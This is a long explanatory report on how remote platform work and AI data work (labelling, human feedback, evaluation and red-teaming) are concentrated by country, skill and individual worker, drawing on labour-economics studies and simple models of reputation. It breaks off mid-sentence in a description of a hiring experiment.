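# Concentration in online labour platforms and in AI labelling, evaluation and red-teaming work

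## What are online labour platforms, and what work do they supply to AI developers?

An online labour platform is a website or company that matches clients with remote workers and handles tasks, ratings and payment. Clients use them to buy software, design, transcription and other work that can be delivered as a file. Freelancer.com, one of the largest, has signed up more than 85 million users since 2009. Employers posted 1.1 million jobs there in fiscal year 2024, according to *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), so most of those accounts cannot have taken part in a job that year.

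In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted a treaty on digital labour platforms. The *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) defines such a platform as a person or company that uses automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate paid work at someone's request, whether online or in a particular place. It also covers intermediaries in a subcontracting chain between platform and worker. The treaty comes into force a year after two countries ratify it, and binds only countries that ratify it.

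AI developers are among the platforms' clients. They buy data work, the human labour that produces, labels, ranks or checks the data for training and testing AI systems. Annotators, who label data or judge a model's outputs, can work remotely (*The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, 2025), whereas a ride-hailing driver has to be in the passenger's city. The technology does not require data work to be concentrated in a few places or among a few participants, but remote work is still concentrated, partly because of how platforms set prices, select workers and keep records of them.

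### Marketplaces, microtask sites and data vendors

On open freelance marketplaces such as Freelancer.com, workers name their own price. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) describes how hiring works there. A client posts a job with a minimum budget, and workers bid with a price and a written proposal. The platform ranks the bids by a reputation score based on the number and strength of each worker's past reviews. The client reads the bids in that order, often talks to a few bidders, and hires one or none. The client and worker then rate each other, and the worker's new rating counts towards their ranking on later bids. The ranking matters because clients receive many bids. Across 114,244 jobs in web programming and internet marketing in 2023, the average job drew about 51.

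*Tendem* (2026), a test of a service that combines AI with human workers, describes how the researchers, as clients, chose among applicants on Upwork, another marketplace. They looked at the experience, price and job-success percentage on each applicant's profile. They preferred the cheapest applicant with more than 80% job success, but also considered promising newcomers.

Microtask sites deal in much smaller pieces of work, such as categorising a product or transcribing a clip. The client or the site sets the price without bargaining, according to a VoxEU article by the researchers behind an ILO survey of about 3,500 microtask workers. Eurofound, the European Union agency that studies working conditions, classes the platform as the party that allocates this "click work". Workers take unpaid qualification tests, and a client who rejects a finished task can damage the worker's rating and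 their chances of getting more tasks. Nearly nine in ten of the people surveyed had done work that clients rejected and did not pay for. A worker's record mainly determines whether they can get tasks, since it would make little sense for a client to read someone's history before buying a task worth a few cents. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) names Microworkers, UHRS, Appen and Clickworker as sites of this kind.

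A data vendor is a company that recruits and manages data workers and sells the results to AI developers. Some vendors are outsourcing firms, where human supervisors manage the staff. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) contrasts them with crowd platforms, where algorithms manage the workers. Other vendors recruit contractors online. One of these, Mercor in San Francisco, pays about 30,000 contractors, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

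Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, describes how a worker with the pseudonym Katya joined the vendor Mercor. An AI interviewer questioned her on camera about her résumé. Some weeks later the company offered her a job, on condition that she sign a contract, submit to a background check and install monitoring software. Mercor set her hourly rate and lowered it for a later, harder project. The vendor selects the worker and keeps the records of the interview, the tracked hours and the reviewers' verdicts. One Mercor agreement lets workers describe what they do only in broad generalities. A worker with a year of excellent work for one vendor may therefore have nothing to show the next, whereas a freelancer on a marketplace has a public rating that other clients there can see.

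Vendors have very few buyers. Dzieza counts about half a dozen AI companies that want this data in bulk. *The AI "data factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (Zhidongxi, 2026) reports that about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The figure comes from a financial document obtained by the technology publication The Information. Large projects can end quickly. Mercor closed one for Meta that had roughly 5,000 workers, citing "scope changes".

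These arrangements overlap. Mercor began as a jobs platform that matched overseas engineers with technology companies, and Eurofound classifies Clickworker as a platform for larger, higher-skilled tasks.

### From the developer to the worker and back

The chipmaker NVIDIA has published an unusually full account of one such project. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, for reports that a chemist, physicist, financier or consultant might ask a junior colleague to write. NVIDIA's vendor recruited people with doctorates, business degrees or equivalent experience, and NVIDIA checked that each recruit had passed a test of their expertise and their understanding of the assignment.

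The annotator then wrote a task based on their professional experience. One finance task was to explain how a vaccination fund raised money on the capital markets, and whether other causes could do the same. Next, the annotator wrote between 15 and 60 criteria for a good answer, each with a justification and a level of importance. One criterion for the vaccination task was that the answer must say that breaching the fund's liquidity policy could harm its rating. A reviewer with experience in the field sent work back for revision, sometimes several times. At some stage, 41.4% of the criteria received a request for improvement.

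Once the criteria had passed, the vendor ran the task through three AI models, and the annotator marked every answer yes or no on every criterion, with a short reason. Each task took 10 to 20 hours. NVIDIA received 80 tasks and 7,347 of these judgements. The researchers had two more annotators with the same expertise repeat 1,127 of them. Agreement was very high, at 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yes-or-no questions about narrow criteria probably make agreement easier, and high agreement is little evidence that the criteria were the right ones.

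Commercial projects are usually less transparent to workers. Katya's managers spoke only of "the client", and her finished tasks went to reviewers she never met. Workers who discover the customer's name may not tell even their colleagues. This lack of information harms the quality of the work as well as the worker, because someone who doesn't know whether a model will advise teenagers or tax lawyers has only the written instructions to go on.

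Developers also keep some work away from vendors. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, an outside contractor's annotators handled only neutral prompts. Annotators affiliated with NASK, a member of the project's consortium, had extra training in safety auditing and handled all the controversial, toxic or adversarial prompts.

### What the workers do

Labelling is the oldest of these jobs and still a large one. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a journalism graduate at Meta reviews AI-generated videos and labels those with visual errors or inappropriate content. Dzieza interviewed a former tutor who listens to speech at a tenth of its normal speed and marks, to the millisecond, when each person starts and stops talking.

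Other annotators supply human feedback, which steers a model towards preferred answers. They either compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, or rate a single answer using a scoring guide. Nieman Lab describes a freelance reporter in California who does this work in half-hour blocks for Outlier, a platform owned by the vendor Scale AI, using real chat histories with the names removed.

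Writing rubrics, the guides used to score a model's answers, is now a distinct job. Models could improve at coding by trial and error because software can check whether a program runs. Software has no such check for a legal memo or an advertisement, so developers pay professionals to specify what a good one contains. Vendors also ask for example answers to go with the rubric, and for "stumpers", which are requests that the current model fails. A Chinese report on AI data companies (Huxiu, 2026) describes the same shift in China, from labels towards complete tasks, simulated working environments and automatic checkers.

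Evaluation is structured measurement of what a model can do or how it behaves. People write the test questions, set the standard and often grade the answers. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) point out that a benchmark can show how often a system gives the most accurate answer, but finding out whether the system improves anyone's work requires observing people use it.

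Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its faults. The term comes from American military exercises in which some of the army's own people played the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) lists who does this work for AI companies: salaried staff, invited experts, crowdworkers, vendors, security firms and volunteers at hacking events. A red team produces examples of misbehaviour rather than the rate a benchmark gives. If it finds none, the model may be sound, or the team may have lacked someone who would think to test it in another language, such as Tagalog.

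### How comparisons train a reward model

A developer can't hire people to judge every answer that a model produces in training, so it trains a second model to predict their judgements. This reward model gives each answer a score, r. The usual formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the scores of two answers A and B into the probability that a person prefers A:

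P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that score highly, including for prompts that no annotator saw.

Mistakes that annotators share do more harm than careless slips, which partly cancel out over enough comparisons. If annotators tend to prefer a confident answer to a correct one, or fail to recognise dangerous chemistry instructions, the reward model learns the same error and training then pushes the main model towards it. Dzieza reports that training on graded answers produced chatbots that were very good at sounding smart but too unreliable to be useful.

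Who the annotators are therefore matters a great deal. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that in 2022 Anthropic let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did little filtering. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the name for this procedure.) The company hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would do as well as a smaller, more carefully checked set. That hope is reasonable if the crowd consists of many people who think differently, but not if a few people supply most of the comparisons.

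Errors in evaluation cause a different harm by misleading developers about the models they already have. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, and Huxiu reports that 59.4% of 138 reviewed problems had substantive faults. A safety test with a similar share of faulty problems could pass a model that should have failed.

### Measuring concentration

Concentration by country measures how much of the work people in each country do. Concentration by skill tier measures how the work is divided among groups with different qualifications and pay, such as general annotators and licensed professionals. Concentration by individual measures how much of the work the busiest people do. Economists use the term "winner-take-most" for a pattern in which a small share of participants gets most of the work or income.

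The simplest measure is the top share, the fraction of all work done by the largest contributors, for example the top five countries or the top 50 people. The Herfindahl index uses everyone's share: square each one and add up the squares. With n equal contributors it comes to 1/n, and with a single contributor it comes to 1. (Competition authorities square percentages instead, so their scale runs to 10,000.)

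In a hypothetical market of 100 red-teaming tasks, five countries receive 20 tasks each. In each country, one person does 16 tasks and four others do one each.

| | By country | By person |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 5 | 25 |
| Shares | 20% each | five people with 16%, twenty with 1% |
| Top share (busiest fifth) | 20% | 80% |
| Herfindahl index | 5 × 0.20² = 0.20 | 5 × 0.16² + 20 × 0.01² = 0.13 |
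| Lowest possible index | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/25 = 0.04 |

Work in this market is split equally among countries but unequally among people, with five of the 25 people doing four-fifths of it. The index for people is still lower than the index for countries. It can never be higher, because splitting a country's share among its residents cannot increase the sum of the squared shares. It is fairer to compare each index with its own lowest possible value. The country index equals its minimum, while the index for people is more than three times its minimum. Dividing 1 by the index for people shows that the 25 people are about as concentrated as 7.7 equal contributors would be. Work can also be concentrated by country but evenly spread among people. If a hundred people in one country do one task each, the country index is 1 and the index for people is 0.01.

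The top share can also miss differences in concentration. Suppose one person did 76 of the tasks and the other 24 people did one each. The top five would still account for 80%, but the index would rise from 0.13 to 0.58. Both measures can also miss a dependence on one person for a particular skill. If ten of the hundred tasks need a virologist and only one of the 25 people is a virologist, that person does 100% of the virology tasks, but this can't be seen in the table.

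The share of work going to the top 1% also depends on who counts as a participant. The 282,789 bidders in Cui and colleagues' data won an average of 0.11 jobs each in the two categories, so at most about one in nine won a job there. The top 1% of bidders is therefore a far larger group than the top 1% of people hired, and its share of the work will be larger. Including unsuccessful bidders doesn't change the Herfindahl index, because a share of zero adds nothing to the sum.

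For ProfBench, NVIDIA let no annotator contribute more than five of the 80 tasks, or 6.25%. With 38 annotators, the Herfindahl index across individuals was therefore at most about 0.045, equivalent to about 22 equal contributors. The cap did not limit geographic concentration. The annotators came from eight countries, and as many as 31 of the 38 could have come from one of them.

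## Where is remote platform work done, and why does it cluster there?

*The global polarisation of remote work* (Braesemann, Stephany and colleagues, 2022) traces 1.8 million jobs on one of the largest freelance marketplaces between 2013 and 2020. Workers in five countries (India, Pakistan, the Philippines, the United States and Bangladesh) did more than half of the projects.

The researchers downloaded the records through the platform's programming interface. They started with projects whose ID numbers they had, then collected the other jobs done by workers on those projects. This procedure probably over-represents busy workers, who had more chances of appearing in the first batch. But the geographic pattern changed little over the eight years and agrees with earlier studies. Each record gave the price of the job, the hourly wage and the worker's city and country. The team matched 66,085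 client and worker locations to statistics on population, schooling, income and internet access in 139 countries and 597 regions within countries.

Most clients were in cities in North America, Western Europe and Australia. Most workers were in South Asia, the Philippines and Eastern Europe, and many poorer countries hardly took part. In 2020 almost every country in Europe and North America had at least ten projects per million inhabitants. Half of the countries in South and Central Asia reached that level, but only a third of those in East Asia and the Pacific and 15% of those in sub-Saharan Africa did.

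Average pay was above $30 an hour in the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia, and about $6 in Bangladesh and the Philippines. Some countries don't fit the general pattern. Kenyans did about as many projects per head as Americans, and South African freelancers earned about as much per hour as Europeans.

### Capital cities

The work also clusters in a few places within each country. Braesemann and colleagues found that capital regions had more than three times as many projects per head as other regions of the same country in the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and in Brazil, Russia, India, Indonesia, China and South Africa. In the rest of the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), capital regions had more than 15 times as many.

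The 15-fold lead doesn't apply to India, the largest supplier, because India is in the first group. A comparison based on capitals also misses clusters elsewhere, such as the software industry in Bengaluru.

Freelancers in the capitals also earned more per hour, by 24% in the first group and 53% in the second. Better schooling and internet access in the capitals seem to explain this. When the researchers compared regions with similar education, income and connectivity, workers in the capitals earned slightly less than those elsewhere.

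Microtask work may be less concentrated in capital cities than other remote platform work. A World Bank note on one of the largest microtask sites finds that its workers are more likely to live outside capital cities than in them. Most people in most countries do, so capitals could still have more workers per head. But small tasks require little training, so it would make sense for them to spread more widely than software projects.

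### Workers, contracts and income

*Where are online workers located?* (Lehdonvirta, 2017) reports that in the first week of July 2017, 24% of workers on four English-language marketplaces were in India, 16% in Bangladesh and 12% in the United States. The marketplaces were Fiverr, Freelancer, Guru and PeoplePerHour, which had at least 40% of the world market by Lehdonvirta's estimate. The figures come from the Online Labour Index, an Oxford Internet Institute project that counted workers, and a country with many workers can still rank low by what they earn. The ranking also varied by occupation. Workers in the Indian subcontinent held 55% of the market in software and technology, while British workers led in professional services such as accounting and law, with 22%.

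Countries rank differently by contracts and income. *Digital Labor Markets and Global Talent Flows* (Horton, Kerr and Stanton, 2018) uses the records of oDesk, a marketplace that merged with a competitor in 2014 and became Upwork. The table shows each country's share of all cross-border work on the platform from its launch to 2014, calculated from the paper's totals.

| Workers' country | Share of contracts | Share of income | Income per contract |
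|---|---|---|---|
| India | 21% | 23% | $570 |
| Philippines | 22% | 19% | $460 |
| Bangladesh | 14% | 4% | $160 |
| Pakistan | 9% | 6% | $330 |
| United States | 4% | 4% | $450 |
| Ukraine | 2% | 8% | $1,780 |
| Russia | 1% | 6% | $2,240 |

Bangladeshis completed six times as many contracts as Ukrainians and earned about half as much. A ranking by contracts alone would put Bangladesh third and Ukraine and Russia far down the list, although Ukraine and Russia together earned about a seventh of the money.

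A country's rank also depends on whether domestic work is counted. The United States ranks seventh by income from cross-border work, with $56 million. Adding the $222 million that American clients paid American freelancers moves it to third, just behind the Philippines.

Counting work per person removes the advantage of a large population. All five leading countries in Braesemann and colleagues' data are among the world's fifteen most populous, so they would have large shares even if everyone were equally likely to freelance. But population leaves much unexplained, since Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria are also very populous and none is in the top five.

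### Newer figures

India's share of platform workers rose sharply between 2018 and 2020 while other developing countries' shares fell, according to an ILO report summarised in BloombergQuint's *India Largest Supplier Of Workers On Digital Platforms*. *Lessons from Online Gig Work in India and Indonesia*, a chapter by Natarajan, Barua and colleagues for the United Nations Development Programme, used later data from the Index and found that India, Bangladesh and Pakistan still had large shares. The number of registered workers in India levelled off between 2017 and 2024, while the number in Indonesia rose considerably. These counts can include inactive accounts and people who have signed up to several sites.

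The series then ended. The Online Labour Observatory's *The Online Labour Index* states that the project stopped all data collection in summer 2024. Other recent figures come from separate samples of single platforms, and none of them is newer:

- On Freelancer.com, 28% of the freelancers who applied for English-language jobs priced in dollars in 2019 were from India, as *Making Talk Cheap* reports.
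- Brinatti, Cavallo and colleagues (2021), in *The International Price of Remote Work*, collected 100,023 profiles of people with earnings on another large platform between 2019 and 2021. India had 20% of them, the United States 17%, the Philippines 12%, and Pakistan and Ukraine about 6% each.
- Singhal and Nigatu (2024), in *Decoding Gender Disparities in Online Gig Work*, sampled 19,092 profiles in July 2023. The United States, India, Pakistan and the Philippines had the most.

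Singhal and Nigatu's sample is a poor measure of market shares. They took about 2,000 profiles from each of ten job categories, so legal services count as much as administrative support, and they used only profiles that the site ranked highly. Both choices probably overrepresent Americans.

Published country shares describe the market in 2024 or earlier and may already be out of date, because demand has shifted between occupations. Natarajan and colleagues report that the number of online jobs prone to automation fell faster after the release of ChatGPT, and that vacancies declined in writing and translation but rose slightly in software. Writing was a speciality of Kenyan and Nigerian freelancers in 2017.

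### How many people do this work?

The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023) estimates that there are 154 million to 435 million online gig workers, or 4.4% to 12.5% of the world's labour force. The low and high figures come from different methods.

For the lower figure, the Bank's team collected published user numbers for about 60% of the platforms it had found and predicted the rest from web traffic. It then divided the total by 1.83, the average number of platforms on which a worker has an account. The result is an estimate of how many people are registered, many of whom never do a job. The team estimated from site visits that about 52 million were active. The method misses much of China, where web traffic is hard to observe from outside.

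The higher figure comes from an online survey shown to people who had mistyped a web address or followed a dead link. A total of 7,015 people in 17 low- and middle-income countries completed it, and 956 of them had done online gig work in the previous year, even if only one small task. The team scaled these answers up to other countries and added an older estimate for North America. It found that its figures for all gig workers were more than four times as high as estimates based on a labour force survey from Vietnam. The true number is probably much closer to the bottom of the range than the top.

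The survey places 51% of online gig workers in East Asia and the Pacific, but that region has only 17% of the profiles in Singhal and Nigatu's sample from an English-language marketplace. China probably explains the difference, since leaving it out reduces the survey's world total to 283 million. The World Bank found 545 online gig platforms, and almost three in four serve a single country or region. India's lead therefore applies to the international, English-language sites, which matter most for work that crosses borders but are only part of the market.

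### Why the cheapest places don't get the most work

Freelancers in very poor countries can afford to charge less than anyone else, so the work would go to them if clients cared only about price. Braesemann and colleagues used regressions to estimate how the yearly number of projects varies between places that differ in one respect but are alike in the others measured. They expressed the number of projects, y, as ln(y + √(y² + 1)), which behaves like a logarithm but can also be calculated when a country has no projects.

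In the country-level results, a country with twice the population has almost twice as many projects. A ten-percentage-point higher share of people with secondary education is associated with about 80% more projects, ten more broadband subscriptions per hundred people with about 50% more, and a doubling of information technology's share of service exports with about 16% more. Countries where English is an official language have about twice as many projects as otherwise similar countries. Higher income per head is associated with slightly fewer projects.

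Together these traits account for 72% of the variation between countries. Remote platform work tends to go to places that are cheap by the standards of London or New York but have schools, broadband and an IT industry. The poorest countries often lack all three.

The researchers also report that countries with higher prices get fewer projects, but this estimate is hard to interpret because they measure prices with a purchasing-power conversion factor. This factor is normally the amount of local currency that buys what a dollar buys in the United States, so it is large for a currency whose unit is worth little, such as the Indonesian rupiah, however cheap the country is. The stronger evidence that low prices are not enough to attract work is how little of it reaches most of sub-Saharan Africa.

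Within poorer countries, a capital had nearly six times the projects of another region with the same population, education, income and internet access. In richer countries, the capital's remaining advantage was small and could have been chance. This difference may arise because the data included the size of the local IT sector only for the richer countries, so the capital's advantage in poorer countries may partly reflect the software firms located there. The six-fold figure is also rough, because most of the regions in poorer countries had very few projects.

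These correlations don't show what would happen if a government laid more cable. The country regression compares different countries in the same year rather than following one country as its broadband improves. Countries with good broadband also tend to have better universities, more reliable electricity and easier access to international payments, so the estimated effect of broadband may include the effects of these. Causation could also run the other way, if freelancers' earnings pay for connections and lead young people to study programming. Since the records cover completed projects, they don't distinguish a region where few people apply from one where clients reject the applicants.

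### Pay by occupation and by country

Braesemann and colleagues found that hourly wages varied more between occupations than between countries. Groups of occupations that rely on computer skills paid $16 to $17 an hour on average, while those that rely on clerical tasks or spoken communication paid $6 to $9. The best-paid occupation was paralegal work, which requires knowledge of the law in the client's country, often the United States, but not an exceptional amount of formal education. Announcers, who record advertisements and similar audio, were also well paid, and many clients wanted an American accent. Both skills are easy to acquire in some countries and very hard in others.

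Brinatti and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the importance of place. In their data, the worker's country accounted for almost a third of the variation in wages, more than occupation, experience, ratings, test scores and every other recorded trait combined. Indian workers' wages averaged a third of American workers', and the gap between rich and poor countries remained when the study compared workers in the same occupation with similar records. The two studies used different records and methods, and either could be right about its own data, but this comparison makes Brinatti and colleagues' study more useful for judging whether location itself matters.

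One reason is that people compare online work with what they could earn nearby. When a country's currency moved by 10% against the dollar, its freelancers' dollar wages moved by about 2%. Exchange rates change the dollar value of local wages but are unlikely to change workers' skills at the same time. *Global earnings disparities in remote platform work* (Lehdonvirta, Hjorth and colleagues, 2021) also attributes the pay gap between countries to poorer job options at home rather than to less competent workers. The paper adds that clients' perceptions of a worker's country can account for a significant part of the gap, though it describes its analysis as exploratory.

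### Which clients hire from which countries

Clients are even more concentrated than workers. Americans paid about 65% of the cross-border income on oDesk and Upwork up to 2014, so the habits of clients in one country can strongly influence where the work goes.

Horton and colleagues studied these flows with a gravity model. Economists use such models to predict trade between two countries from their size and the distance between them, by analogy with the pull between planets. For clients in country i and workers in country j, a version of the model is:

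expected payments from i to j = exp(aᵢ + bⱼ + β₁ × distance + β₂ × language + …)

aᵢ captures how much country i buys overall, and bⱼ how much country j sells overall. The remaining terms cover factors specific to the pair. The model can therefore estimate whether Australians buy more from the Philippines than the two countries' totals would suggest, but it can't explain why the Philippines sells so much overall.

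Distance still reduced trade, even though the work is delivered online. After allowing for the other factors, the most distant quarter of country pairs traded about 53% less than the closest quarter before 2011, and about 35% less from 2011. Each hour of time difference reduced payments by nearly 2%. A common language raised them by about 23%, although this result depended on how a common language was defined. Payments were about three times as high between countries whose income per head differed by more than $10,000 as between those where it differed by less than $5,000. So cheap labour draws work from rich countries to poorer ones, even if it doesn't determine which poorer countries get it.

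Among the main foreign countries that supply online work to American clients, online earnings were almost unrelated to exports of goods to the United States. China was a very large exporter of goods, but its freelancers earned only about a tenth as much from American clients as India's did.

Horton and colleagues also estimated how American clients respond to price. If American freelancers raised their bids by 1%, their share of contracts would fall by about 2.1%, but the share going to foreigners would rise by only 0.04%. The researchers concluded that clients leave the platform rather than look in another country. But their model makes this result likely from the outset, because it assumes that clients who give up one option spread across the others in proportion to those options' existing shares. "Hire nobody" has by far the largest share, since only about 11% of job openings on the platform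 led to a contract. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that clients are loyal to a country.

### Early contracts and the Indian diaspora

Past hiring is better evidence of habit. Country pairs with 10% more online trade before 2011 had 3.7% more afterwards, even after Horton and colleagues allowed for distance, income, language and offline trade. Clients may return to countries where earlier hires went well. They may also generalise from a single hire. A study of Rentacoder, an early marketplace for programmers, found that after hiring someone, employers revised their opinion of all workers from that person's country.

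If early choices last, it matters what causes them. *Diasporas and Outsourcing* (Ghani, Kerr and Stanton, 2013) examined whether people of Indian origin living abroad had steered oDesk's early work to India, using data from the platform's founding in 2005 to August 2010. oDesk didn't record ethnicity, so the researchers estimated it from the names of the people hiring. A client called Patel or Chatterjee, for example, was very likely to be of Indian origin. The method can't reliably separate Indian names from Pakistani or Bangladeshi ones.

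Clients of Indian origin were 16% more likely than others to hire in India. The difference mattered most for a client's first contract, and clients who were satisfied with their first choice of country tended to stay with it. The researchers attribute the first choice mainly to a preference for working with people of one's own group, but they could not tell whether clients of Indian origin favoured India or other clients avoided it. *Diasporas and Outsourcing* (Ghani, Kerr and Stanton, 2012), an earlier version of the paper, put the difference at 32% and found that it grew as clients gained experience. The two versions disagree so much about the size and timing of the difference that the exact figure deserves little weight.

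On either estimate, the diaspora was too small to explain India's lead. Clients of Indian origin placed 3.9% of American contracts, while 29% of American contracts went to India. A 16% higher likelihood of hiring in India adds between four and five percentage points to India's share among these clients, which raises its share of all American contracts by only about 0.2 of a point. Diaspora clients could also have helped indirectly, by giving workers a first job and the review needed to win others, but only 5.7% of the workers in India who completed at least three jobs had started with an overseas client of Indian origin.

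The diaspora may matter more in countries where it is large. Across 92 countries, Horton and colleagues found that a one-percentage-point higher share of people of Indian origin in a country's population was associated with an increase of about one point in the share of its contracts going to India. The estimate fell by half when they excluded one firm in the United Arab Emirates that had outsourced a very large number of contracts to India.

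### Agglomeration

Economists call the tendency of work to gather where skills, firms and infrastructure already are agglomeration. Braesemann and colleagues consider it the main force behind the geography of platform work. A programmer in a city with many software firms can learn a specialised skill in a local job, hear from colleagues which tools clients want, and take local work between online contracts. This makes it easier to offer something that few others can. Someone with the same laptop in a small town has fewer chances to learn and is more likely to compete for data entry, where applicants are plentiful and pay is low. (A worker's own record of past jobs matters as well, and Braesemann and colleagues find that it counts for more in some occupations than in others.)

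It is hard to tell how much of this the city causes. Ambitious and well-educated young people move to capitals for many reasons, and they might have done well online wherever they lived. Either process would produce the same map of projects. Comparing freelancers' earnings before and after they move would help to separate the two, but Braesemann and colleagues' regressions compare places rather than people.

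Freelance agencies show more directly how local ties can help. An agency is usually a small group of online workers, most of whom live near one another. Clients see the agency's rating on each member's profile, so a newcomer can benefit from the reputation of established colleagues. Horton and colleagues describe evidence that newcomers in agencies are much more likely to find work than those on their own, and that this advantage fades with experience. In Singhal and Nigatu's sample, about 20% of Indian freelancers belonged to an agency, compared with 4% of Americans. A beginner in India is thus more likely to have someone nearby who can help with a first contract, which may be one way an early lead sustains itself.

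Platform work can also cluster outside big cities. Horton and colleagues mention remote Russian towns with plenty of technical talent left from the Cold War, where people use the platforms to earn good pay that the local economy can't offer.

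## Why do a few workers get most of the jobs?

Most people who register on an online labour platform never find paid work there. Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany (2021), in *How many online workers are there in the world?*, estimated that platforms worldwide had 163 million freelancer profiles. About 14 million of them, or 9%, had ever obtained a job, and 3.3 million, or 2%, had completed at least ten projects or earned at least $1,000. These estimates are rough because, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *How big is the online labour workforce?*, the researchers had data from only 162 of 351 platforms and extrapolated to the rest. A March 2021 draft put the number who had ever obtained a job at 19 million and the more active group at 5 million. The World Bank's larger figure of 52 million active workers comes from website visits, so it can include people who look for work and don't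 find any.

Many of those profiles are inactive or duplicates, and the share of freelancers without any jobs varies widely in records from single platforms. Kässi and Melia (2023), in *Good gigs if you get them*, found that about two-thirds of the Indian freelancers in one platform's data for 2018 and 2019 got no job. Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025), in *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets*, collected the profiles of data-entry freelancers in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, 44% of whom had never completed a job and 62% of whom had completed two or fewer. Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu also cite an ILO report in which the share who had never completed a job ranged from 27% to 77% across five large platforms.

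Activity is also uneven among the rest. Cui (2025), in *Bidding for Reputation*, studied seven months of PHP programming jobs on Freelancer.com. Bidders made 25 bids on average, but the median was two. Half of all bids came from workers who already had at least 23 good reviews. Hourly pay also varies on microtask sites. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2017) reports low hourly earnings for most workers, with a long tail of higher earnings.

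There are two main explanations for gaps like these. One is that the busiest workers are slightly better than the others, and the market turns a small difference in ability into a large difference in work. The other is that they are no better, but had some early luck that brought them more work. This matters to AI developers because relying on a few annotators may improve the data if they are better than the rest, but otherwise only reduces the number of people whose judgement counts.

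### Rosen's superstar model

The first explanation comes from the economist Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). His model assumes that buyers see lesser talent as a poor substitute for greater talent, as when an audience would rather hear one excellent singer than three mediocre ones. It also assumes that one performance can serve many buyers at little extra cost, as a recording can. Better performers can then charge more and reach more buyers. Since income is the price multiplied by the number of buyers, it rises faster than ability.

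Suppose 10,000 people want to learn Spanish, and teacher A is 2% better than teacher B. If both sell a recorded course for $20, nearly everyone may buy A's, which would earn A close to $200,000 and B almost nothing. If they give private lessons instead, A runs out of hours after a few dozen students, and the others have to go to B or someone else. A can charge slightly more than B, but only by as much as the 2% improvement is worth to students.

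Hourly work doesn't meet the condition that one performance can serve many buyers, because a worker can sell each hour only once. The other condition can still hold, because three people who know no virology can't replace a virologist, so scarce knowledge can command a high hourly rate. Fixed-price work loosens the limit on hours a little, since a programmer can reuse code and sell it to several clients. In data work, a rubric may be reused like a recording, to score a very large number of answers in training, but an annotator paid by the hour earns nothing extra from that reuse.

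When workers are plentiful, small differences in ability can decide who works at all. Suppose 100 people each want 40 hours of work a week, but clients have only 800 hours to offer. If every client can see who is best, the top 20 people work full time and the other 80 get nothing, even if the 20th and 21st are almost equally good. This market is winner-take-most, but it has no superstar incomes because nobody earns more than a full week's pay.

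### Cumulative advantage

Early luck can produce large gaps even among equals. Clients prefer workers with reviews, and each job brings another review, so a small lead tends to grow. Economists and sociologists call this cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect, a name the sociologist Robert Merton gave it in a 1968 article on scientific careers. *Reputation systems and recruitment in online labor markets* (Lukac and Grow, 2020) applies Merton's term to freelancers. Researchers don't use these terms consistently, though. Braesemann and colleagues mention a "super star effect" when they describe research in which reputation increases inequality, which is closer to Merton's idea than to Rosen's.

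The simplest model of how reviews lead to more jobs is called a Pólya urn. Two identical workers, A and B, start with one review each. Each new job goes to one of them with probability proportional to their number of reviews, and whoever gets the job gains another review.

A and B are equally likely to win the first job. If A wins it, A has two of the three reviews and therefore a two-thirds chance of winning the next one. The chance that A wins both jobs is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the chance that B wins both is the same, which leaves a 1/3 chance that they win one each. After two jobs, A is therefore equally likely to have won none, one or two.

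This pattern holds for any number of jobs. If A wins k of the first n jobs, the probability of any particular order of wins is

k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

where k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. There are n! / (k! (n − k)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1), which doesn't depend on k. After 100 jobs, A is as likely to have won 3 or 97 of them as 50.

In the long run, A's share settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It has a 1/4 chance of ending up above three-quarters and a 1/4 chance of ending up below one-quarter, so there is an even chance that one of the two workers gets over three-quarters of the jobs. If a coin toss decided every job, the chance of such a lopsided split after 100 jobs would be less than one in a million.

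The first few jobs matter most. If both workers start with ten reviews instead of one, the chance that either gets over three-quarters of the work falls to about 2%. When the same model has 25 identical workers who start with one review each, the busiest five end up with 51% of the jobs on average.

### What a first review is worth

Pallais (2013), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, tested how much a first job helps workers by hiring applicants at random on oDesk in 2010, so that those hired and those not hired were equally able on average. Pallais advertised data-entry jobs of about ten hours, and 3,767 people applied at $3 an hour or less. Pallais hired 952 of them to copy census records into a spreadsheet, and publicly rated those who did the work from one to five on speed, accuracy, punctuality and attention to instructions. The ratings were scaled to resemble those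 that other clients gave.

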